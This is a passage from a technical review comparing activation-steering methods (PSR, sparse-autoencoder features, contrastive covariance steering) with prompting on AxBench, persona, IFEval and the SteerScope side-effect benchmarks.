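With activation matching, A-PSR closes 163% of the gap on the 2B model and 110% on the 9B model. Heyman and Vandeputte also ran the prompt themselves, which makes their comparison more reliable than the one for FLAS. In their runs, the prompt scored slightly less than in the original paper, 0.720 on the 2B model and 1.054 on the 9B model. A-PSR beats those scores by 0.151 and 0.066.

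A-PSR's scores come without confidence intervals. If they vary between concepts about as much as PrOSV's did, the difference between two 500-concept averages has a standard error of about 0.02. Both leads over the re-run prompt would then be too large to be chance, although this estimate leaves out variation between training runs. FLAS appeared in the same month and scored higher on held-in concepts (1.025 and 1.185), but its answers could be twice as long.

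The token-specific coefficient is the most novel part of PSR, but it accounts for the smallest part of the gain. On the 9B model, a constant vector trained for likelihood at one layer scores 0.633. Switching to activation matching adds 0.270, editing all layers adds 0.150, and the coefficient adds 0.067. The coefficient still matters for the comparison with prompting, because the constant all-layer edit only ties with the re-run prompt. On the 2B model, editing all layers makes by far the biggest difference, and adding the coefficient under the likelihood objective lowers the all-layer score from 0.792 to 0.690.

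On the 9B model, S-PSR scored 0.900, very close to the constant vector (0.903), RePS (0.892) and PrOSV (0.905). These methods use different losses, and PrOSV edits only four tokens, but they all add one fixed direction at layer 20, so about 0.9 may be near the limit for such methods on that model. HyperSteer, which computes a new direction for each instruction, scored 1.091 at the same layer.

On the 2B model, activation matching at a single layer worked badly. S-PSR's answers followed the instruction nearly as well as prompted ones (1.724 against 1.760) but averaged only 0.433 for the concept, so the edit did little damage but was too weak to bring in the concept. Heyman and Vandeputte don't explain the contrast with the 9B model. Layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model but only halfway through the 9B model. Perhaps the prompt's effect has spread over several directions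 by that depth in the 2B model, and one vector can no longer match it.

The three average ratings show what A-PSR gains and loses:

| Method | 2B, concept | 2B, instruction | 2B, fluency | 9B, concept | 9B, instruction | 9B, fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (re-run) | 0.719 | 1.760 | 1.072 | 1.055 | 1.858 | 1.132 |
| All layers, constant | 1.016 | 1.281 | 1.022 | 1.260 | 1.550 | 1.044 |
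| All layers, A-PSR | 1.064 | 1.427 | 1.042 | 1.202 | 1.743 | 1.096 |

All of A-PSR's advantage over the prompt comes from the concept rating. On the 2B model, that rating rises by 0.345 while the instruction rating falls by 0.333. The overall score still goes up because so many prompted answers contain no trace of the concept and score 0. On the 9B model, the concept rating rises by 0.147 and the instruction rating falls by 0.115. Someone who cares more about getting a relevant answer than about always including the concept might reasonably prefer the prompt, especially on the smaller model.

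The coefficient mainly improves the instruction rating. On the 9B model, the constant edit expresses the concept more strongly than A-PSR does but drifts further from the request. This fits the finding about tokens, because an edit that leaves most of the recipe alone should harm it less.

### How a copy can score higher than the prompt

An exact copy of a prompt would fail wherever the prompt fails. According to the plain-language summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, PSR can do better because it "learns from the cases where prompting succeeds". For the persona and formatting tests described below, Heyman and Vandeputte had each model write answers with the steering instruction in its prompt. They then discarded most answers that lacked the trait or format, or that made little sense, so PSR learned mainly from answers where the prompt had worked.

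The PSR paper describes no such filter for AxBench, where one would have been less useful because GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, wrote the training answers. Gemma often leaves out the concept when given the steering prompt, but those failures never enter the training data. In activation matching, Gemma processes the steering prompt followed by GPT-4o-mini's answer, and PSR learns the changes that the prompt causes in Gemma's activations on a text that does contain the concept. With the likelihood objective, PSR learns directly to make GPT-4o-mini's answer more probable.

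PSR also has an adjustable strength, α, which a written prompt lacks. Once an edit has captured the prompt's effect, raising α can double it. PSR can use this on AxBench, which tunes α for each concept. In an independent re-run, Yang and colleagues also found A-PSR ahead of prompting on the overall score, and they got the best results on the 2B model with a factor of 2.

On AxBench, A-PSR benefits from training on the answers of a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, and from a choice of strengths, but the published scores don't show how much each contributes. Testing A-PSR with α fixed at 1 would show how much the choice of strengths helps, and training it on Gemma's own prompted answers would do the same for GPT-4o-mini's answers.

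Heyman and Vandeputte checked how closely the intervention copies the prompt's effect, using sycophantic answers from Llama-3.2-3B. They divided the size of the difference between the two effects by the size of the prompt's effect, so doing nothing gives an error of 1. From layer 10 onwards, A-PSR's error was lower than the error between two differently worded prompts for the same trait.

Constant vectors at every layer also came fairly close. A constant vector at a single layer had an error above 1 at that layer, so it matched the prompt worse there than no steering would, but its error fell below 1 in later layers. By layer 26, its effect had begun to vary across tokens as the prompt's does. Later layers apparently shift some of the effect to the tokens that a prompt would affect most, which may be why constant vectors lose so little on AxBench.

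### Personality traits

The persona test uses three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). For each trait, a model answers 20 questions ten times each. One judge rates how strongly the answers show the trait, and another rates their coherence, both from 0 to 100. To make the comparison fair, Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted α until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The scores below are averages over the three traits, and all the trained edits use activation matching.

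| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| All layers, A-PSR | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| All layers, constant | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| One layer, S-PSR | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| One layer, constant | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |

A-PSR beats the prompt on all three models, but its leads of 1.0 and 0.7 on the Llama models are practically ties. It wins clearly only on Qwen, where the prompt works least well. Training on successful examples should help most there, because there are more failures to leave out.

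The coefficient raises the single-layer scores by 9 to 25 points. Editing all layers helps even more, and PSR and the constant edit then score about the same. At equal coherence, S-PSR still scores well below the prompt. It can express the traits much more strongly if its answers are allowed to become less coherent, scoring 91.1, 98.8 and 83.3 at a coherence of 80.

### Formatting rules, with and without the written instruction

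IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. It contains 541 prompts with 25 kinds of constraint, according to *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026). *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) adapted IFEval to test whether a steered model obeys a rule that is missing from its prompt. Its method uses difference-in-means vectors and adjusts the strength so that each token ends up with a similar amount of the vector. The measurements of Δᵢ show that real prompts don't act that evenly across tokens.

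Heyman and Vandeputte used the adapted test with α fixed at 1, so PSR was tested at only one strength. The PSR rows use the likelihood objective. Each number is the percentage of answers that obeyed the rule, averaged over rule types.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, no steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Stolfo and colleagues' method (re-run) | 29.0 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 30.8 |
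| S-PSR | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| A-PSR | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Prompt and S-PSR | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

A-PSR's accuracy is within four points of the prompt's on the three weaker models, but on Gemma-2-9B it is 71.9%, 13.8 points below the prompt's. Reaching that accuracy also lowers coherence to 82.3, compared with 94.8 for the prompt. Activation matching is nearly as accurate on that model (71.3%), with coherence of 95.1.

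Part of the deficit comes from rules that contain a number or a phrase, such as "Include two sections". A single edit for "multiple sections" cannot specify how many. Excluding the five types of rule that need such details, A-PSR beats the prompt by 5 to 11 points on the three weaker models. On Gemma-2-9B it still trails the prompt, 78.1% to 85.4%.

For some of the other rules, activation matching barely reduced its loss during training. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that a prompt's effect on these rules doesn't lie along one direction per layer, so no choice of strengths could reproduce it. They suggest extending PSR to several directions per layer. The likelihood objective usually does better on this test because it doesn't require the activations to match. On AxBench, one direction per layer was enough to outperform the prompt, perhaps because mentioning a topic is a simpler change than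 obeying an exact rule.

Zhu and Zhu steered only the final prompt token or a span of five tokens starting there, and found that the better method depended on how the model usually responds. Prompting worked well for getting the answer to a maths problem in a box, which models tend to do anyway. Steering worked better for getting plain text.

Keeping the written rule and adding S-PSR beats both the prompt alone and S-PSR alone on all four models, by at least 7 points (last row of the table). Stolfo and colleagues' method also improved on the prompt when combined with it, though only slightly on Mistral. An edit can help in combination with a prompt even when it does almost nothing alone. On Gemma-2-9B, a constant single-layer vector reached 13.4% accuracy without the rule, but adding it to the prompt raised accuracy from 85.7% to 91.5%. The vector may be too weak to introduce a format but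 strong enough to make the model use it more often once the prompt has made it likely.

Adding S-PSR to prompting lowers coherence by 6 points on Mistral, 4 on Gemma-2-2B and 2 on Phi-3-mini, but by only 0.2 on Gemma-2-9B. Heyman and Vandeputte report no combined score for AxBench. Combining the two would also give up one advantage of steering, that it needs no instruction in the prompt, but someone who only wants the most reliable behaviour has little reason to use only one of them.

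## Selected and computed directions from sparse autoencoders and covariance subspaces

The methods covered so far train their edits on example answers. Other researchers tested whether a better choice of direction would improve two untrained methods that did badly in the first AxBench results, sparse autoencoders (0.165 on average) and difference-in-means (0.239). Both improve a good deal, but neither matches prompting on AxBench.

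### What a feature detects and what it produces

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns the activations h into a long list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder uses z to rebuild h:

z = σ(h·W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = z·W_dec + b_dec

The function σ sets small values to zero. A feature is one position in the list z. The encoder determines which texts activate it, and the feature's row of W_dec is the direction that steering adds. AxBench's labels reflect the texts that activate a feature, but the steering test depends on adding its direction, which may have an effect that the label doesn't describe.

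*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes two features in Gemma-2-2B. The first, at layer 8, is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately has no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly makes the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The second, at layer 22, steers the model successfully, making it write about a girl in a crowd whose hair is a mess.

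To tell such features apart, Arad and colleagues first multiply a feature's direction by the model's output matrix, which shows the 20 tokens it promotes most. They then give the model the neutral text "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. The output score is the resulting increase in

(1 − r/V)·p

where p is the probability of the best-placed of those 20 tokens, r is its rank among all possible next tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. It takes about six seconds per feature. In a sample of 6,800 features, those with high output scores were mostly in the last third of the model, and few of them were also good detectors of the tokens they promote.

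### Filtering features by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues then ran AxBench's 9B concepts and dropped every feature whose output score fell below a threshold.

| Minimum output score | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original AxBench run) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| None (Arad and colleagues' run) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
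| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

One paper concludes that careful selection closes most of the gap between autoencoders and the other methods. With the strictest filter, autoencoders beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 (0.470 to 0.401) and reach 87% of its score at layer 20.

But at layer 31, three quarters of the improvement over the original run came before any filtering. Arad and colleagues used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tested mathematical concepts with maths problems, which makes those concepts easier to include in an answer. They also averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers before taking the harmonic mean, which can only raise the score compared with AxBench's order. They took the other methods' scores from the original paper, so those methods had none of these advantages.

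The filter also leaves out any concept whose feature fails it, rather than finding a better feature, so the method can't help someone who wants to steer toward that concept. Any method's average would rise if it could skip the concepts it handled worst, and Arad and colleagues don't report how the prompt did on the concepts that remained.

*From Input to Output* (2026) tested the same output score filter on the 500 layer 20 concepts of the 2B model, using a measure that accounts for how many concepts each filter keeps. A new filter, based on a language model's reading of what each feature detects and produces, did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output score. These figures imply that the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. The result covers only one model and one layer, but it makes me doubt that the output score is a general fix.

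### Building a direction from several features

Gerlach (2026), in *Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders*, kept all 500 concepts and looked for better features for each one. The method, SAELogits, uses AxBench's 144 training examples but no gradient training:

1. Run the examples through the model and record the activations of each one's final token at the chosen layer.
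2. Encode them with the autoencoder.
3. Rank the features by how much more active they are on the examples with the concept. Gerlach combined two rankings, one that favours features active on many of these examples and one that lets rarer features through.
4. List the tokens that each top feature promotes.
5. Have a language model, GPT 5.2, read these lists and keep a small set of features that fit the concept without overlapping.
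6. Add up the directions of the chosen features, weighted by their average activation and adjusted so that a better-fitting feature never counts for less than a worse one.

At layer 31 of the 9B model, SAELogits scored 0.351, compared with 0.140 for AxBench's own autoencoder features and 0.158 for difference-in-means using the same examples. It still trails ReFT-r1 (0.401) and is far behind RePS (0.624) and the prompt (1.072). Its score is probably a little low, because Gerlach used one steering strength for every concept to save on judging costs. In a separate test with six emotions on the same model, using a single strength lowered the score from 0.702 to 0.624.

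Only 31 of the 500 concepts had a chosen set that included the feature their label originally described. This is good evidence that the labelled feature is often a poor choice for steering, although Gerlach didn't check this by steering with each rejected feature individually.

The AxBench team had already tried using the labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept. On Stanford NLP's leaderboard, that version scores 0.143 at layer 31, nearly the same as the original's 0.140. Being good at detecting a concept doesn't seem to make a feature good at producing it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) similarly found that, across 90 autoencoders, those with more interpretable features steered only slightly better (a correlation of 0.298).

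### New labels, and therefore new concepts

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels with tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with words like "baseball". They tested each feature against each tag, predicting that a post has the tag if the feature is active on a large enough share of the post's tokens. They scored the predictions on false alarms and misses, dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each forum.

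On Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums then scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA, which had reached about 0.6. In one example, a user asked how to say "good evening" in French. With the alcohol feature amplified, the model answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly. This response received an overall score of 1.5.

The new labels change the concept being tested. "Baseball" and "alcohol" are far easier to bring up and recognise than many of AxBench's concepts, such as names and places linked to legal cases. The procedure also starts from the features and picks the tags that suit them best, whereas AxBench requires a method to produce each concept on its list.

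The match with LoRA is not a like-for-like result, because the LoRA score comes from the old concepts. LoRA would probably do better on new labels such as "baseball" too, since prompting's scores clearly rose when Jørgensen and Hansen tested it on them. Prompting also stayed ahead of the features overall, and Jørgensen and Hansen call their features "not fully competitive with prompting".

Easier labels don't explain the whole improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave the selected features their old labels back, those features still steered better than randomly chosen features with old labels. Features with the new labels nearly matched the prompt on the concept rating, so most of the remaining deficit must come from relevance and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and expect prompting to remain the better tool in production.

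Removing the output score from their procedure made little difference, which again suggests that the score matters less than the first filtering results implied. The procedure may not carry over to other models, since Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the autoencoders available for it.

### Removing what other concepts share

Difference-in-means is weak in a different way because its vector captures any average difference between the two sets of training texts. If many of the bridge examples happen to answer questions about cooking, the vector will push the model towards cooking as well as bridges.

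Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use the other concepts to work out what to remove. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), needs no gradient training either. Let μₜ be the average activations for the target concept and μ the average over all concepts. The starting vector is

δ = μₜ − μ

Next, for each concept c, they compute a matrix S_c, the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over its examples. For any direction u of length 1, uᵀ·S_c·u is the average squared distance of that concept's examples from μ along u. They then form

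A = Sₜ − r·(average of S_c over the other concepts)

so that uᵀ·A·u is high when the target's examples lie far from the common average along u and other concepts' examples don't. The number r sets how heavily the other concepts count. The k directions with the highest values are the leading eigenvectors of A. With these as the columns of a matrix W, the steering vector is

v = W·Wᵀ·δ

which keeps the part of δ that lies along those k directions and drops the rest.

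Suppose the average squared distance along a "bridge" direction is 9 for the target and 1 for other concepts, and along a "cooking" direction it is 10 for the target and 12 for the others. With r at 1, the directions get values of 8 and −2. CCS would keep "bridge" and could drop "cooking", even though the target's examples lie further out along "cooking".

Xenos and colleagues tested this by planting such a confound. For ten concepts, they drew about 90% of the training examples from one cluster of topics. The plain vector δ's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, while CCS still scored 0.543. The plain vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the planted topic direction, compared with 0.071 for CCS.

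### CCS against the prompt

Xenos and colleagues tested 50 AxBench concepts on three models. The fixed version of CCS uses k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept, while the tuned version uses values of k and r selected for each concept.

| AxBench score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| CCS, tuned per concept | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| CCS, fixed k and r | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
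| Best other activation method | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| No steering | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Tuned CCS beats the best of six other activation methods by 0.28 to 0.32, but the six don't include ReFT-r1, RePS or any of the other stronger trained methods on AxBench. Prompting beats CCS by 0.19 on all three models.

Tuning k and r for each concept adds 0.14 to 0.19, though some of that may be luck. Xenos and colleagues chose k and r by a vote across three splits of the test instructions, then chose the steering strength that scored best on those same instructions. In Bao and colleagues' tests, choosing strengths this way raised RePS's score by 0.145. The prompt had nothing to tune, so its true lead over CCS is probably larger than 0.19. The version with fixed k and r, whose strength is still tuned, leads the other activation methods by 0.09 to 0.17,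 and I trust that margin more.

On the other three benchmarks, CCS beats the prompt on every model. TruthfulQA combines truthfulness and informativeness, BIG5 measures five personality traits, and Emotion measures how strongly a text expresses emotions such as fear or surprise. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B, out of 100:

| Method | TruthfulQA | BIG5 | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, tuned | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
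| Difference-in-means | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Prompt | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| No steering | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |

Even difference-in-means beats the prompt on all three, so the prompt's weakness explains part of the result on this model. On TruthfulQA, prompting made the model perform worse than no intervention. The prompts were short instructions, and a better-written one might well have helped. On Qwen3-8B, CCS leads on BIG5 by only half a point (86.3 to 85.8).

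Xenos and colleagues suggest that explicit instructions are especially good at controlling topics, which is what AxBench mostly tests. The scoring probably matters too. For BIG5 and Emotion, a steering method's score is the strongest expression it reaches while fluency and relevance stay above 85. This favours methods with adjustable strength, since a fixed prompt can't be adjusted to go right up to that limit.

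CCS also held up better than prompting in long conversations. Over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on concept fell from 93% to 80% with CCS, and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. That test covered only five concepts and didn't measure whether the later replies answered the user.

### How much of the gap came from weak entrants

For autoencoders, SAELogits gives the most reliable estimate because it used every concept and the standard judge. At layer 31 of the 9B model, AxBench's autoencoder features scored 0.932 below the prompt. SAELogits closes 0.211 of that gap, or 23%. The output-score filter nominally closes 35%, but with a different judge and fewer concepts.

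In Xenos and colleagues' tests, CCS with fixed k and r closes 40% to 45% of the gap between difference-in-means and prompting, and tuned CCS closes 65% to 71%. Much of this improvement comes from subtracting the average of all concepts instead of the average of texts without the concept. On Gemma-2-9B, that change raises the score from 0.48 to about 0.66 before any projection.

The weakness of these two methods therefore explains much of why the lowest scores in AxBench's first table were so low, but little of the gap between prompting and ReFT-r1, the best steering method in that table. SAELogits still scores below ReFT-r1, and the filtered features beat it only at layer 31, under easier conditions. CCS might beat ReFT-r1, since CCS scores 0.84 on Gemma-2-9B and ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 at layer 20, but those scores come from different judges, concepts and answer lengths, and Xenos and colleagues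 didn't run ReFT-r1.

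## SteerScope, an independent comparison that counts side effects

Most of the scores so far come from the teams that invented the methods, and each team chose its own training data, answer length and tuning. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods under shared conditions in an evaluation suite called SteerScope. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a prompt without also causing more side effects. A-PSR still beat the prompt on AxBench's overall score, but FLAS and HyperSteer, which had scored above the prompt on held-in concepts in their original tests, did not.

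### One test for 23 methods

SteerScope uses AxBench's Concept500 set, judge and three ratings. It tests methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and every single-layer method edits layer 20. The methods include RePS, PSR, HyperSteer, FLAS, ReFT-r1, LoReFT, LoRA, two kinds of prompt and a range of untrained methods. As a control, Yang and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector from examples with shuffled labels.

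For SteerScope's training data, DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, wrote 72 new pairs of answers for each concept. Unlike in AxBench's data, both answers in a pair respond to the same instruction, and only one contains the concept. DeepSeek-V3.2 also wrote the steering prompts, whereas AxBench used GPT-4o-mini for that.

AxBench lets a method use a different steering factor for each concept. SteerScope gives each method one factor for all concepts, the one with the highest average overall score. This avoids the noise of choosing a factor based on five answers, but it lowers the scores of methods whose best factor varies between concepts. Yang and colleagues chose the factor on the same answers they scored, and they acknowledge that this may inflate the scores of methods that have a factor to choose. Each average covers about 5,000 answers, so the inflation should be small.

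### Eleven side effects in one number

AxBench measures two side effects, lost relevance and lost fluency. SteerScope adds nine more measures:

- general knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), easy maths problems (MATH) and checkable instructions (IFEval)
- common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and two measures of social bias (BBQ)
- the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, and the share of harmless requests that the model refuses (both from JailbreakBench)

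For each measure, the side effect is the change from the unsteered model, as a fraction of the measure's range:

d = (unsteered score − steered score) / range

The sign is flipped for metrics where a lower score is better, so a positive d always means that steering made things worse. The combined side effect is the unweighted average of the eleven values. Suppose a vector lowers relevance by 0.5 on its 0 to 2 scale, lowers MMLU accuracy by 10 percentage points, and changes nothing else. Its values are 0.25, 0.10 and nine zeros, which average 0.032.

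### Concept expression against side effects

Yang and colleagues plotted the combined side effect at every steering factor against concept expression. Each adjustable method therefore appears as a curve from weak to strong steering, while a prompt is a single point. Side effects generally rose with concept expression. On both models, wherever an activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than the model-written prompt, it also had a larger combined side effect.

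The curves make this a stronger result than a comparison at one chosen strength would be. At its best factor, A-PSR expresses concepts more strongly than the prompt, but none of the 14 factors tested, including lower ones, put it ahead on both concept expression and side effects.

At its chosen factor, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.20 on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. All four numbers measure the change from the unsteered model, not from the prompted one. Yang and colleagues plot the prompt's combined side effect but don't give its value, so exactly how much larger A-PSR's was is unknown.

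Most of that damage falls outside AxBench's ratings. In a separate test on the 9B model, A-PSR lowered relevance by 0.198 and fluency by 0.104. Losses of that size would contribute only 0.014 to the combined 0.12, leaving nearly nine tenths of the total to the other nine measures, though the two tests used different sets of concepts. By the same calculation, those nine measures account for a little over three quarters of the total on the 2B model.

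One likely reason is that a model can ignore a steering prompt when it doesn't suit the question, whereas a vector changes the activations whatever the question is. For example, a model told to "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" will probably still answer a multiple-choice question with a sensible letter. Bao and colleagues' arithmetic results fit this explanation, since steering lowered accuracy far more than prompting did.

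A-PSR may still suit some users better than the model-written prompt, because it reaches levels of concept expression that the prompt doesn't, and they may accept its side effects. It is also fairly easy for a method to avoid being beaten on both concept expression and side effects at once, since one that hardly steered would have almost no side effects. The prompt's result is impressive because the prompt also steers strongly, raising the concept rating by about 1 point on text concepts.

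Steering occasionally helped on other tasks. At low strengths, some vectors raised the 2B model's MMLU accuracy above its unsteered level. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors, the gains disappeared or turned into losses, so the gains came from the vectors' particular direction, not from just any small disturbance.

### Does the result depend on the weights?

A plain average treats a 10-point loss in maths accuracy as being as bad as a 10-point rise in unsafe answers, but few users would weigh them equally. To test how much the choice of weights matters, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions. For each set, they checked whether any other method, at any strength, beat the prompt on both concept expression and combined side effects.

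| How the weights vary | 2B, prompt beaten | 9B, prompt beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| All sets of weights equally likely | 0.17% | 0.08% |
| Concentrated on a few measures | 11.4% | 7.9% |

The result therefore holds for almost anyone who cares about a broad range of side effects, but it is less certain for someone who cares about only one or two. Even then, the best method may not be an activation method. On the 9B model, a fixed one-line prompt expressed text concepts more strongly than the model-written prompt and slightly improved fluency, so it would rank first if fluency were the only side effect counted.

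The random weights also cover the choice of scale, because dividing a measure by a different range has the same effect as changing its weight. They don't cover the choice to let gains cancel losses in the combined number. A vector that left the model unable to write a coherent answer to a harmful request could therefore count as a safety improvement and offset some lost maths accuracy. The percentages also don't account for sampling error, which could change the outcome of close comparisons, since five of the eleven measures use only 50 concepts.

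Different methods often came out worst on different measures, especially on the 2B model. Rankings by refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or even negatively with most of the other rankings. Someone with a specific use in mind would learn more from the separate measures than from the average.

### AxBench's overall score in the re-run

Yang and colleagues give full numbers for a test with 50 text concepts and 20 English instructions per concept. The tables below show each method's change from the unsteered model in the three ratings and the overall score. All methods start from the same unsteered model, so the difference between two rows equals the difference between the two methods' scores, and these changes are enough to calculate the share of the gap closed.

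On Gemma-2-2B:

| Method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Overall | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.312 | −0.484 | −0.068 | 0.947 | 126% |
| LoReFT | 1.207 | −0.420 | −0.038 | 0.877 | 108% |
| Prompt, model-written | 0.957 | −0.111 | −0.014 | 0.844 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.078 | −0.304 | −0.028 | 0.798 | 88% |
| RePS | 0.919 | −0.479 | −0.169 | 0.633 | 47% |
| FLAS | 1.061 | −0.671 | −0.146 | 0.615 | 42% |
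| Prompt, one-line | 0.765 | −0.304 | −0.019 | 0.601 | 38% |
| HyperSteer | 0.793 | −0.343 | −0.156 | 0.584 | 34% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | −0.319 | −0.206 | 0.449 | 0% |
| S-PSR | 0.784 | −0.592 | −0.377 | 0.321 | −33% |

On Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Overall | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.410 | −0.198 | −0.104 | 1.180 | 134% |
| Prompt, model-written | 1.084 | −0.038 | −0.042 | 1.028 | 100% |
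| Prompt, one-line | 1.453 | −0.514 | 0.026 | 0.985 | 90% |
| S-PSR | 1.223 | −0.326 | −0.142 | 0.935 | 79% |
| LoReFT | 1.225 | −0.389 | −0.130 | 0.917 | 75% |
| HyperSteer | 1.246 | −0.442 | −0.092 | 0.913 | 74% |
| RePS | 1.387 | −0.663 | −0.142 | 0.879 | 67% |
| FLAS | 1.150 | −0.412 | −0.183 | 0.854 | 62% |
| LoRA | 0.819 | −0.187 | −0.105 | 0.690 | 25% |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.241 | −0.910 | −0.218 | 0.576 | 0% |

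A-PSR beats the model-written prompt by 0.102 on the 2B model and 0.152 on the 9B model. If scores vary between concepts as much as they did in Bao and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-32B, the standard error of each difference is about 0.06. In that case, the 9B lead is probably real, but the 2B lead could be due to chance. Heyman and Vandeputte's results lend some support to A-PSR's lead. They also found it ahead, using different training data, and on the 2B model it gained about as much on concept scores and lost about as much on instruction scores, relative to the prompt, as it does here.

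RePS did slightly better than in its original tests at layer 20, where it closed 44% and 59% of the gap.

### Why FLAS and HyperSteer fell behind

In their original tests on held-in concepts, HyperSteer closed slightly more than 100% of the gap on both models, and FLAS closed 232% on the 2B model and 125% on the 9B model. In SteerScope, neither closed more than 74% on either model.

The most likely cause is the number of training concepts. Both methods originally learned from about 16,000 concepts, but SteerScope trains them on 500. In the scaling test by Jin and colleagues, FLAS needed more than 1,900 to outperform prompting. The comparison isn't exact, because that test used concepts held out from training and SteerScope tests concepts the methods were trained on.

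HyperSteer's network also had only four layers, instead of the 22 and 34 in the best original versions. This probably matters less, because Sun and colleagues found that a much shallower network did almost as well on held-in concepts.

FLAS lost an advantage in answer length because SteerScope limits every answer to 128 tokens, half of what Jin and colleagues allowed. But the shared steering factor can't explain FLAS's lower score, because Jin and colleagues had also used one flow time for all concepts.

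The prompt was harder to beat on the 2B model, too. An overall score can't be negative, so the prompt's gain of 0.844 means it scored at least 0.844, compared with 0.731 in the original benchmark. DeepSeek-V3.2 may write better steering prompts than GPT-4o-mini, and the test leaves out code and maths concepts, which seem to be harder. A-PSR's concept rating rose by 1.31 on these 50 text concepts, compared with 1.20 on the full set of 500.

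SteerScope is therefore a fair test of FLAS and HyperSteer for someone who has examples for 500 concepts. It doesn't refute the original scores, which came from versions trained on about 32 times as many concepts.

### Two ways to write the prompt

The one-line prompt is a fixed sentence that tells the model to include content related to the concept, even if the answer then makes no sense. On the 2B model it is worse than the model-written prompt in every column, as its answers express the concept less and lose more relevance.

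On the 9B model, the one-line prompt expresses the concept more strongly than A-PSR does (1.453 against 1.410). The larger model seems to follow the instruction so literally that its responses become less relevant. Blunter wording can evidently have some of the same effect as a higher steering factor, although people can't adjust wording as smoothly as a number.

### Other languages and smaller training sets

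Yang and colleagues repeated the test with instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, but kept the training examples in English. In another test, they trained the methods on 24 labelled answers per concept instead of 144, and averaged the results over five random selections. The table shows gains in the overall score over the unsteered model. The two tests use different concepts and different ways of sampling the model's answers, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

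| Method | 2B, other languages | 9B, other languages | 2B, 24 examples | 9B, 24 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, model-written | 0.846 | 0.978 | 0.785 | 1.062 |
| Prompt, one-line | 0.591 | 0.848 | 0.620 | 1.061 |
| A-PSR | 0.867 | 1.134 | 0.628 | 0.914 |
| LoRA | 0.735 | 0.650 | 0.392 | 0.095 |
| RePS | 0.363 | 0.672 | 0.202 | 0.583 |
| HyperSteer | 0.335 | 0.698 | 0.251 | 0.714 |
| FLAS | 0.262 | 0.597 | 0.053 | 0.171 |

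In the other languages, the model-written prompt kept 100% of its English gain on the 2B model and 95% on the 9B model. A-PSR kept 92% and 96% and still outperformed the prompt, though only slightly on the 2B model. RePS and HyperSteer kept 57% on the 2B model and 76% on the 9B model, and FLAS kept 43% and 70%.

Switching from English to other languages usually hurt the rest of the answer more than it hurt the concept. On the 2B model, RePS raised the concept rating by 0.919 in English and 0.893 in the other languages, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.479 to 0.820. FLAS was an exception, as its concept gain on that model fell from 1.061 to 0.465.

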